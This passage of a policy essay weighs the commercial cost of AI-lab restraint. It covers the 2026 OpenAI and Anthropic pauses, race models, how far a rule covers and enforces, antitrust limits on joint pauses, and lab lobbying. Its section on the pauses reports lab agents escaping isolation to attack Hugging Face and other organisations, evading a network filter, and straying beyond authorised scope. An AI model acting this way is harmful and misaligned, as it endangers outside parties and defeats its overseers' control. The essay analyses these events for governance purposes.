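The clause makes most sense for misuse. If anyone can already use a rival's unprotected model to plan a cyberattack, OpenAI prevents few attacks by refusing to help. The clause makes much less sense for accidents inside a lab, like those of 2026. If OpenAI's own agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) escape during training, OpenAI's activity causes the harm, and a competitor's carelessness does not reduce it.

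### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during its own misconfigured evaluations. Both companies then stopped some of their work.

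| What the lab held back | What came before | How long | Visible commercial effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August: reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned training run of that type | The Hugging Face attack | Two weeks for the first; until 28 August for the large run | Little; GPT-6 Astra launched on 3 September |
| Anthropic, by 31 August: external cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | The three breaches | Several weeks for the training environments | Little; new models launched on 1 and 22 September |
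| OpenAI, by 25 September: all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | An agent evaded a network filter on 20 September | Until OpenAI trusts its added safeguards | None yet visible by the end of September |
| OpenAI, September: the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | No new date announced with the decision | A lost October launch |
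| Anthropic, November: pretraining of its next frontier model | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks | None at once; current models stayed on sale |

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. Pretraining comes earlier and gives the model its general knowledge. OpenAI described its August pauses in a September 2026 post, "Path to Astra", and Anthropic described its own in a 31 August post, "Improving our alignment and security efforts". Accounts of OpenAI's September pause differ. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, said the agent's escape past the filter caused the pause, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. A *Wall Street Journal* report, relayed by Reuters, made public the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

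Most of what the two labs paused was internal work, such as training runs, which customers don't use directly, so the pauses didn't drive any customers to competitors at first. They will hurt the labs competitively later if the next model is late or worse than it would have been. The safety benefit was immediate, because agents that are not running cannot attack anyone. The claim that the harm would continue almost unchanged without the firm is therefore wrong for this kind of restraint.

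Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was different, since customers would have used it. But OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, so it gave up only the improvement between the two. The displacement would have been larger if OpenAI had withdrawn its leading product, which neither company did in any of these episodes.

Karnofsky's prediction that rivals would treat a pause as an opportunity was not cleanly tested. Google announced its Gemini 4 Argon model on 30 September, two days after the report that OpenAI had shelved its own model. But Google must have been preparing the model for months, and it restricted access at first. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested in September that the industry did not need to slow down, but he also said that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. When Amodei called that month for labs to slow their progress, Sam Altman agreed in principle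 and matched one of Anthropic's commitments, to admit outside evaluators. Several labs were therefore under the same pressure at once, so their behavior does not show how they would have responded to a lab that paused alone.

Anthropic's delay in November comes closer to unilateral self-restraint, because no accident forced it. Amodei said the company would use the time to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment, or how reliably they act as their developers intend. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* reports that the company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, including some senior technical leaders. It had also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) adds that the employees came from the teams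 that make models more capable, so Anthropic gave up research effort as well as time.

Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American labs are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are six to twelve months behind. Six weeks would use up about half of a three-month lead over Anthropic's nearest rival, or about a quarter of a six-month lead over China. These proportions assume that rivals keep their pace and that a late start delays the release by the same amount, though the additional safety work might make that delay longer or shorter.

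Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, and said it might lengthen the wait over time. Amodei, its chief executive, recommended 60 to 90 days in the same essay, more than four times as long. The difference roughly indicates how much caution a lab may think it can exercise alone, although a company might also start with a short wait to learn how it works.

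Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for its mission. His examples, as the blogger thezvi lists them in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, include aggressive filtering of biology questions, delaying the model Claude Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Thezvi agrees that such choices set Anthropic back, but suspects that other considerations sometimes forced Anthropic to make them. Amodei was replying to the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose own list of Anthropic's decisions included the rewritten policy, deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on speeding up AI research.

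Amodei also claims more broadly that restraint spreads. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. If so, a careful lab also reduces risk at its competitors. But the evidence is his own account, and as thezvi pointed out, candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. The spread of safety policies after 2023 is better evidence, since Anthropic published first and eleven companies followed. But those competitors copied a document, which is a much smaller sacrifice than a pause.

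### Why Anthropic's growth does not settle the matter

Anthropic has the strongest reputation for caution of any AI lab, and its revenue growth seems at first to refute the claim that competition punishes restraint. In February 2026 the company put its annualised revenue (the latest period's sales projected over a year) at $14 billion. By the end of July the figure had more than quadrupled, to over $65 billion, according to a single source cited by Reuters.

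But the penalty for restraint is the difference between what a company earns and what it would have earned otherwise, which can't be determined from its growth alone. If Anthropic would have reached $80 billion in revenue without its precautions, then they cost it $15 billion, almost a fifth of that revenue, even though outsiders saw only rapid growth. It is equally possible that customers chose Anthropic because they trusted it, in which case restraint raised its sales.

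Also, almost all of this growth came before the pauses of August and November, so it is weak evidence of how they affected sales. Starting a model's training six weeks late cannot reduce sales until customers would have been using the model, and by then many other things that affect sales will have changed.

Demand for Anthropic's models was also unusually high in 2026. Amodei said that revenue and usage grew about 80-fold on an annualised basis in the first quarter, while the company had planned capacity for tenfold growth. A lab loses little by turning customers away when it already has more than it can serve. So even a reliable estimate of what Anthropic lost through restraint that year would not apply to a weaker lab, or to Anthropic in a slower market.

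Sales may also be the wrong measure, because a lab can prosper while losing its place at the frontier, which Anthropic says it needs for its safety work. Investors' reactions are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's shares, first sold to the public earlier that month, rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay. But they had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before, so the rise may have been unrelated to the delay.

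OpenAI's figures have the same problem, and the data are worse. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported annual recurring revenue of nearly $70 billion at the end of September. A mid-August report had put it at over $40 billion. A rise that large in seven weeks, during a period of pauses, would suggest that the pauses did no commercial harm, but it is equally possible that the two reports measured different things.

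### A penalty from the state

The heaviest visible penalty for restraint in 2026 came from the US government. Anthropic had won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, but it refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use them for any lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026, three days after Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had previously reserved for firms with ties to foreign adversaries.

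The designation threatened much more than the contract, because military contractors might have to stop using Claude in their military work. Anthropic sued in March and told the court that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A federal judge in California blocked the measures later that month. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under another law. Meanwhile, the dispute won Anthropic some customers, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's chart of free apps in the United States.

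Competition did not cause this penalty, and a safety law that applied equally to all labs would not have prevented it unless the law also limited what the government could demand of them. But a competitor did replace Anthropic, as the second premise predicts. Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks. It said the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. If those terms hold in practice, some of the limits Anthropic fought for survived, although it lost the business. If they do not, its refusal mainly changed which company's models the military uses.

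## How a rule or agreement that binds every firm changes the outcome

When a law makes every firm take the same precaution, a careful firm no longer loses customers to careless ones. Amodei gave much the same reason for preferring regulation to voluntary restraint, writing that regulating all American frontier companies "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily" (quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*). How much of the competitive disadvantage a rule removes depends on how much of the industry it covers, whether firms obey it, and what it requires of them.

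### Coverage

In the earlier example, one firm's restraint reduced the industry's risk only from 1 percent to 0.92 percent, because much of its business went to careless rivals. A rule that every firm obeyed would reduce the risk to 0.2 percent, because customers who changed suppliers would be moving from one careful firm to another.

Coverage is the share of an industry's risky activity that a rule reaches and that complies with it. Suppose the risk is 1 percent with no coverage and 0.2 percent with full coverage. At 80 percent coverage, the covered activity contributes 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 percentage points and the rest contributes 0.2 × 1 = 0.20, for a total risk of 0.36 percent. If a quarter of the covered activity then moves to uncovered firms, coverage drops to 60 percent and the risk rises to 0.52 percent.

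If uncovered firms are no more careless than all firms were before the rule, activity moving to them can at worst cancel the rule's benefit, and only if all the covered activity moves. The rule does harm if activity moves to much more dangerous firms. If a quarter of the covered activity moves, total risk is higher than before the rule when an industry made up only of the uncovered firms would pose a risk above 3.4 percent. If half of it moves, that threshold is 1.8 percent.

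These sums again treat risk as proportional to output. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which only the winner's safety matters, allows a second test. Take five teams that do not know anyone's capability, with the settings that gave an 80 percent chance of disaster. Suppose a rule forces complete safety on every team it covers, and an uncovered team knows this and chooses whatever safety level suits it best. If winning with an AI that works is worth 1, the model's assumptions imply these results:

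| Teams the rule covers | Expected payoff, covered team | Expected payoff, uncovered team | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.04 | 80% |
| Four of five | 0.10 | 0.36 | 23% |
| All five | 0.20 | – | 0% |

When the rule covers four of the five teams, the fifth wins 59 percent of the time, and each covered team wins about half as often as it would if the rule covered everyone. An incomplete rule therefore leaves much of the competitive penalty in place. The covered teams still do better than they would with no rule, because the uncovered team can win without cutting many corners, which makes disaster much less likely. On these numbers, a lab could sensibly support an incomplete rule, though it would prefer to be the one left uncovered.

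A law's coverage can also shrink after it passes. According to an article in Lawfare, the definitions of AI in many state and federal bills may not fit future models, which could then escape the rules.

### Making firms comply

A firm that cares only about profit obeys a rule if the expected penalty exceeds the gain from cheating. If skipping a safety delay is worth $2 billion and the regulator catches one violation in five, the fine must be more than $10 billion to deter the firm. If the regulator catches one in twenty, the fine must be more than $40 billion.

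In the five-team race, when all the teams are supposed to be careful, a team that secretly chooses its own safety level raises its expected payoff from 0.20 to 0.36 of the prize. To deter this, the expected penalty must be at least 16 percent of the prize. If the regulator catches one cheat in ten, the penalty must be at least 1.6 times the prize. With only two teams, the gain from cheating is about 4 percent of the prize, so a small group of labs is easier to police than a large one.

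Fines also can't be collected after extinction, so a regulator has to catch violations before the disaster, which requires seeing inside the labs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. If such access raised the chance of catching a cheat from 10 to 80 percent, the necessary penalty in the five-team race would drop from 1.6 to 0.2 times the prize.

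That works only if the evaluators are willing to report what they find. The American Conservative objected that METR receives part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. It also reported that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. A statute could have a public agency choose and pay the evaluators, which a lab cannot credibly arrange on its own.

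### What the rule has to require

A disclosure rule, which makes labs publish information such as test results, may not affect the race, because a lab that publishes an alarming report can go on building as fast as before. If the reports show that two labs are nearly level, they could race harder, according to the race models. Disclosure is still useful indirectly, because Anthropic's promises to match careful competitors lapse when it lacks evidence about them, and mandatory reports could supply that evidence.

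Audits stop a lab from gaining an advantage by lying about its precautions, but a lab can still gain one by promising very little unless the auditor applies a common standard. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites Boeing's 737 Max as an example of self-regulation failing under competitive pressure, since Boeing hid the aircraft's limitations while trying to catch up with Airbus. Aircraft makers already needed a regulator's approval to sell a new model, but the American regulator had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, so the case is also a warning about binding rules with weak inspection.

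The power to block a release goes further, because a lab gains nothing from skipping a safeguard if it then cannot sell the product. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei was asking for this power by June 2026. A rule that covers only releases would not have applied to the accidents of that summer, which happened during training and evaluation. It would also let a lab use an unreleased model to speed up its own research. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that in November Amodei proposed letting regulators block training and internal use too.

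Limits on pace address the race most directly. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when a jurisdiction develops AI above a given level of capability. Amodei has suggested one such limit, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps to build its successors. A lab that waits 75 days on its own loses 75 days to its rivals, but if they all wait as long, a lab that was three months ahead is still three months ahead.

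Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power. Regulators would stop a lab from passing a threshold until its safety measures had improved to match. He named no values for the thresholds, and the effect depends almost entirely on them. A lax threshold would put labs on equal terms just as a strict one would. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants to outlaw superintelligent AI, considers slowing down insufficient even if the rule binds every lab equally. "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," he wrote in reply to Amodei, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

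### A weak rule on the wrong firm

Firms can fully comply with a safety rule and still end up with a less safe product than they would have made without it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a generalist, such as a lab that builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist, such as a healthcare company that adapts the model for its field. The regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for one or both of them. The generalist then decides how much to invest in safety and performance, and the specialist builds on the result and takes the product to market. Either firm can refuse to take part. They share the revenue in fixed proportions, and each pays for its own work.

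A weak minimum safety standard that applies only to the specialist can make the finished product less safe. The generalist knows that the law will require the specialist to meet the standard, so it does less safety work itself.

A simplified example that leaves out performance shows how this happens. Suppose two firms split revenue equally, each unit of safety adds 8 to that revenue, and adding b units costs a firm b². With no rule, each firm adds 2 units, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product has 4 units of safety, and each firm earns (4 × 4) − 2² = 12.

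Now suppose the law bars the specialist from selling a product with fewer than 3.5 units of safety, which is less than the two firms were already providing. The generalist can then add nothing and leave all 3.5 units to the specialist, who earns 1.75 and still does better than by quitting. The law makes the product less safe and raises the generalist's earnings from 12 to 14.

A stronger rule that binds both firms solves this problem. If the law requires 4 units of safety from the generalist and 8 in the finished product, each firm adds 4 units and earns (4 × 8) − 4² = 16. Safety doubles, and both firms make more money than they did without regulation. The law assures each firm that the other will do its part. Without it, they could not reach this outcome, because each pays the whole cost of its own safety work and receives only half the revenue from it.

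Laufer and colleagues prove that weak rules can backfire in this way whenever costs are quadratic, as they are here, and the unregulated market already rewards some investment in both safety and performance. The harm occurs only when the required minimum is no higher than the level of safety the firms would have reached without the rule. It can also occur when a weak rule covers both firms, but never when the rule applies only to the generalist.

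The model has only one generalist, so it doesn't cover races between labs. Its firms also earn money from safety, whereas few customers will pay for a lower risk of extinction. Its conclusion about which firms a rule should target probably still applies. A hospital that adapts an AI model cannot undo an escape that happened while the lab was training it, and a law about hospitals gives the lab no reason to prevent one.

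### Whether regulation could make extinction more likely

Some people who fear extinction from AI also fear that regulation could make it more likely. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* illustrates this worry with short fictional scenes. In one, a safety researcher suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities, but her manager orders her to work on its trouble recognising people with facial tattoos, because the regulator will not approve the model otherwise. Congress wrote the rules before anyone knew of the danger she suspects. In another, the regulator approves enormous computing runs for big labs and defence contractors but refuses a harmless experiment on how models work internally, because the applicants have no standing relationship with the government.

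The remaining scenes concern who is left to build AI. In one, the United States closes its labs out of fear, and researchers move to countries that it cannot pressure. Within four years AI is as advanced as before, but the work is spread across countries that care less about safety. In the last, a licensing law bans powerful open-source models, and the few companies that sell access to AI double their profits and come to dominate the economy. The scenes illustrate patterns and are not assigned probabilities, and some could not happen together.

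*AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* focuses on laws that politicians pass for other reasons. Suppose a law requires labs to prevent jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and to stop models from helping with biological weapons. The labs spend billions of dollars and succeed. They then legally go on training more capable systems, and advocates have to persuade legislators that the worst danger was always a different one. The post adds that governments may want to own AI if they are told it is a powerful weapon. The author later noted that the post no longer fully represented their views.

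Commenters replied that advocates can both warn about extinction and support modest rules, and that early policy work gives them experience and contacts they will need later. One argued that even a flawed law gets people used to treating AI as an unsafe industry, which would improve the response to a serious accident. He compared two strategies. The first has a 50 percent chance of success if AI advances gradually and none if it advances suddenly, while the second has a 5 percent chance either way. If a gradual advance is 80 percent likely, the first strategy has a 40 percent chance of success. On his figures, it remains the better choice unless a gradual advance is less than 10 percent likely.

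Much of this dispute is about whether a weak law makes a strong one harder or easier to pass, and neither side offered evidence from actual legislation. The risk that rules will divert researchers from the most important safety work is more concrete, since a lab has a limited number of them. That risk is a reason to let regulators revise rules quickly, but it does not show that having no rules would be safer, because competitive pressure can also lead a lab to take researchers off that work.

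### Foreign competition

A law that binds every American lab still leaves out labs in China. At the 2025 AI summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". The following month, OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, when Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

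*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this position the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri argues it relies on three false assumptions: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that regulation greatly slows innovation, and that a country makes itself safer by racing without safeguards.

He argues that a lead would not last, pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. He sees no sense in giving up safety permanently for an advantage that disappears so quickly. But opponents can cite the same figure, because a rival that catches up this fast could overtake a country that slows down for a year. The value of a short lead depends on whether AI that builds better AI could make it permanent. If so, a few months might be decisive,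 but winning would protect nobody if the winner could not control what it had built.

Abiri's evidence on innovation comes largely from environmental policy. He credits emission standards with creating the carmakers Tesla and BYD, and cites a research review that found environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. The comparison fits some AI rules better than others. Emission standards also apply to imported cars, so they do not put domestic carmakers at a disadvantage in their own market. An American law could likewise cover Chinese models sold in the United States, but not models that China trains and uses at home. An audit might take a lab little time, but a limit on pace is meant to slow labs down, so Abiri's claim that regulation does little to slow innovation cannot extend to it.

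His last argument is that deregulation endangers the country that adopts it. He expects that without oversight, cyberattacks and disinformation would spread in the near term, small groups would later get help with biological weapons, and companies would eventually deploy systems that nobody can control. This is his best point against the foreign-competition objection, because AI agents that escape from an American lab would endanger Americans whatever China does.

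If American labs account for 80 percent of the risky activity and only they obey the rule, risk would fall from 1 percent to 0.36 percent. Foreign labs would cancel that gain only if a great deal of activity moved abroad, or if they were far more dangerous than American labs were before the rule.

Amodei would try to limit such movement by pairing a slowdown with controls on chip exports to China and better protection against model theft. He also wants measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model. These measures could make an agreement with China harder to reach. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called his proposal an attempt to shut China out of AI governance. The two governments have nonetheless agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in November.

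### Promises that depend on rivals

Firms can also try to bind one another without a law, by making conditional commitments. OpenAI's charter contains an early example, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025). OpenAI commits to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that shares its values, and start helping it, if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. But the charter leaves OpenAI to decide whether a rival fits that description.

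Anthropic made a broader promise in a mid-2026 essay on AI that designs its own successors, saying it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It said a credible pause would require several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions. The labs would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

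A conditional commitment protects the firm that makes it, since the firm gives up nothing if its rivals carry on. But if two labs each promise to pause when the other does, they can both keep their word without ever pausing, so somebody has to set a date. A statute sets one and gives a public authority the power to inspect the labs and punish any that continue.

Employees of the labs asked for help with this problem in July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. More than 1,200 people signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI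 (quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing it deliberately.

The statement did not ask any company to slow down. thezvi endorsed the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* but described it as a request to prepare mechanisms for later use. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself. Fist and Khan support such preparation in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* because they think the US can take useful steps now that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated.

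The signatures show that the fear of moving first is common inside the labs, including among senior staff. But they bind nobody, and a person can sign such a statement without giving up any revenue or time. The 2023 open letter asked for a pause, which would have required the labs to give up much more, and none complied.

### Amodei's proposal and the White House accord

Six weeks later Amodei went further than the statement he had signed, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs should slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By 2026 the models could deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, and he believed even one or two extra years of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

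His plan had three steps. The first was for Anthropic to admit embedded evaluators, which it immediately committed to do. The second was for frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and the third was for their governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic could take only the first step alone, and that step makes a slowdown easier to verify without requiring one.

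He defended working on voluntary standards alongside legislation by saying that "passing laws can take time, and AI is advancing very quickly", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The argument has some force, because an agreement that begins this year could do more good than a better law passed after dangerous systems have arrived.

Altman had already said in July that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, he and Hassabis backed Amodei. Musk wrote "Dario is right" without endorsing a specific policy, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. The essay therefore led OpenAI to make a matching promise on evaluators, the least demanding step, but did not lead to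 an agreed limit on speed.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted Amodei's account of a commercial race to the bottom but asked whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A company in that position has reasons to favor a slowdown that preserves the current ranking. Even if its concern is sincere, the public has no vote on a standard the labs set among themselves and no remedy if they drop it.

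On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as did Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report "Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development". Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's report on the signing described it as voluntary and legally unenforceable.

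The accord covers more of the industry than any single lab's policy, and a public promise to a president may be awkward to break. But a company that breaks it faces no fine or order to stop. The accord's reported terms also concern how a company supervises itself, so a lab could honour all of them and still race. Two months later Amodei argued that self-regulation was not enough, because one company that failed to comply could endanger the public. He wanted compliance to be compulsory, as it is for makers of aircraft and medicines.

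### Whether competitors may agree to pause

Labs could try to solve the enforcement problem with a contract in which each agreed to pause, submit to inspection and pay if it cheated. In the United States such a contract might be illegal, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main antitrust law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, but they condemn a few kinds whatever the justification, such as agreements to limit output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) points out that a joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

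He applies the law to a scheme proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until the danger has been investigated and reduced. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is small, because there is no agreement. If the labs sign a formal pact, the risk is high. If each lab signs a separate contract with a shared auditor that can trigger pauses, the scheme is easier to defend than a pact, but one lab's failed test still limits another lab's output.

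The same commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties that would make a pause work would also prove in court that the labs had an agreement.

A public safety defence might not protect labs from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient about AI, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside any transaction. But a lab would still risk years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits from state attorneys general even if the federal government chose not to sue. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* adds that existing exemptions, including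 the one for joint research and production, give only partial protection.

Several changes short of a safety statute would help. Another article in Lawfare suggests an exemption modelled on the existing one for sharing information about cyber threats. It also suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue new guidance that they would weigh the merits of good-faith safety research instead of condemning it automatically. Guidance would not bind private plaintiffs or the states, so it would reduce the risk without removing it.

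Some critics oppose any exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request "a ruse", and The American Conservative predicts a cartel that would protect Anthropic and other incumbents from new competitors. The danger is real, since an agreement to delay new models could also let labs keep charging high prices for old ones. Felstead himself opposes a general exemption and wants only a narrow mechanism, with conditions that stop labs from using it as cover for ordinary collusion.

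A law that required labs to stop at specified thresholds would largely remove the antitrust problem, because firms that obey a legal duty are not conspiring. It would also bind a lab that refused to sign any agreement. Felstead considers such a law the cleanest solution, but in June 2026 he saw no sign that Congress was about to pass one.

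## What AI labs have asked lawmakers for

By June 2026, when Felstead looked for a law that would make labs stop at set thresholds, the labs had spent three years telling lawmakers which rules they would accept. In judging each request, it helps to know whether the lab wanted a rule stricter than its existing practice and whether it spoke while the outcome was still open. A lab that wants its own habits written into law gives up little except the freedom to change them. Endorsing a bill that the legislature has already passed may protect it from a veto or repeal, but can't have helped it pass.

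| Measure | What it required | What the labs said and did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, proposed 2021 | Heavy duties for "high-risk" AI, and separate duties for makers of general-purpose models | OpenAI lobbied to keep its general-purpose models out of the high-risk class | Became law in 2024 |
| US licensing agency, 2023 | A federal licence for the most capable models | Altman proposed it | Congress did not create one |
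| California SB 1047, 2024 | Safety plans, a means of shutdown, audits and liability | Anthropic sought amendments, then gave qualified support; OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Musk backed it | Passed, then vetoed |
| Moratorium on state AI laws, 2025 | A ten-year halt to most state regulation of AI | Amodei opposed it; OpenAI and Google had already asked Washington to override state rules on frontier models | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
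| California SB 53, 2025 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | Anthropic endorsed it shortly before the final vote; OpenAI and Meta welcomed it once it was law | Law |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | Similar duties, after late amendments | Anthropic criticised an early version; Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the final one | Law, effective January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Similar duties plus independent audits | Anthropic and OpenAI both say they supported it | Law |
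| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Federal audits, incident reports and emergency orders | OpenAI praised parts of an earlier draft | Not passed; under revision in December 2026 |
| Four California bills, 2026 | Rules on AI assessors, auditors, children's chatbots and gene synthesis | OpenAI endorsed all four | Had passed the legislature when OpenAI endorsed them |

### A licence in Washington, an exemption in Brussels

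In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. He also called for independent audits. At the time, OpenAI could train and release models without anyone's permission, so his proposal would have required far more of the company than it was already doing. But no such bill was close to passing, and the request placed no obligation on OpenAI unless Congress acted on it.

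*TIME* reported in June 2023, based on documents it obtained from the European Commission, that OpenAI had lobbied to soften the EU's draft AI Act. The Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. In a 2022 paper, OpenAI had argued that GPT-3 was not itself high-risk, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. The company had also resisted an amendment that might have classed ChatGPT as high-risk because it produces text that people could mistake for a human's.

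Altman could hold both positions consistently, because the high-risk class was designed for particular uses of AI and the licence he proposed was meant for models with extreme capabilities. Still, the Brussels lobbying is better evidence of what OpenAI would accept, because the company was bargaining there over duties it would soon have to meet.

The final Act required makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them for severe risks and report serious incidents, among other duties. In 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that companies could follow to show they complied. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, saying the code went further than the law.

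### SB 1047

California's SB 1047 was the first American bill to make several labs take a position on binding rules for catastrophic risk. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, hire outside auditors and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They would also have been liable if they failed to take reasonable care and their model contributed to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

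Anthropic wrote to the legislature in July 2024 offering to support the bill if it was amended. It objected above all to enforcement before any harm had occurred. It wanted the state to let companies design their own safety plans and to hold the companies responsible if a catastrophe followed, with courts taking the quality of the plan into account. It also asked lawmakers to drop a proposed state agency to oversee frontier models.

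Wiener accepted much of this in August. The amended bill dropped the new agency and no longer let the state attorney general seek penalties from a negligent company before its model had done harm or posed an imminent threat. On 21 August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. The bill had already passed the state senate and was a week from final passage. Newsom's signature was much less certain, so the letter could still influence his decision.

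The change in enforcement weakened the bill most against existential threats, since nobody can sue a company after human extinction. Anthropic argued for the change on the grounds that the science was too young for officials to prescribe safeguards in advance. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei later defended the company's caution in 2023 and 2024 on similar grounds. He wrote that it was unclear at the time what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, and that a law written too early might have burdened companies while missing the real risks.

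That defence is only partly convincing, because in 2023 Anthropic thought it understood the dangers well enough to write capability thresholds and matching safeguards into its own policy. But a company can revise its policy whenever it finds a mistake, as Anthropic did repeatedly, whereas a legislature might take years to correct a statute.

OpenAI opposed the bill outright on the same day that Amodei sent his letter. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that Congress rather than the states should regulate frontier safety. Wiener replied that Kwon's letter did not criticise a single provision of the bill. Two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, pointed out that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it when lawmakers proposed some.

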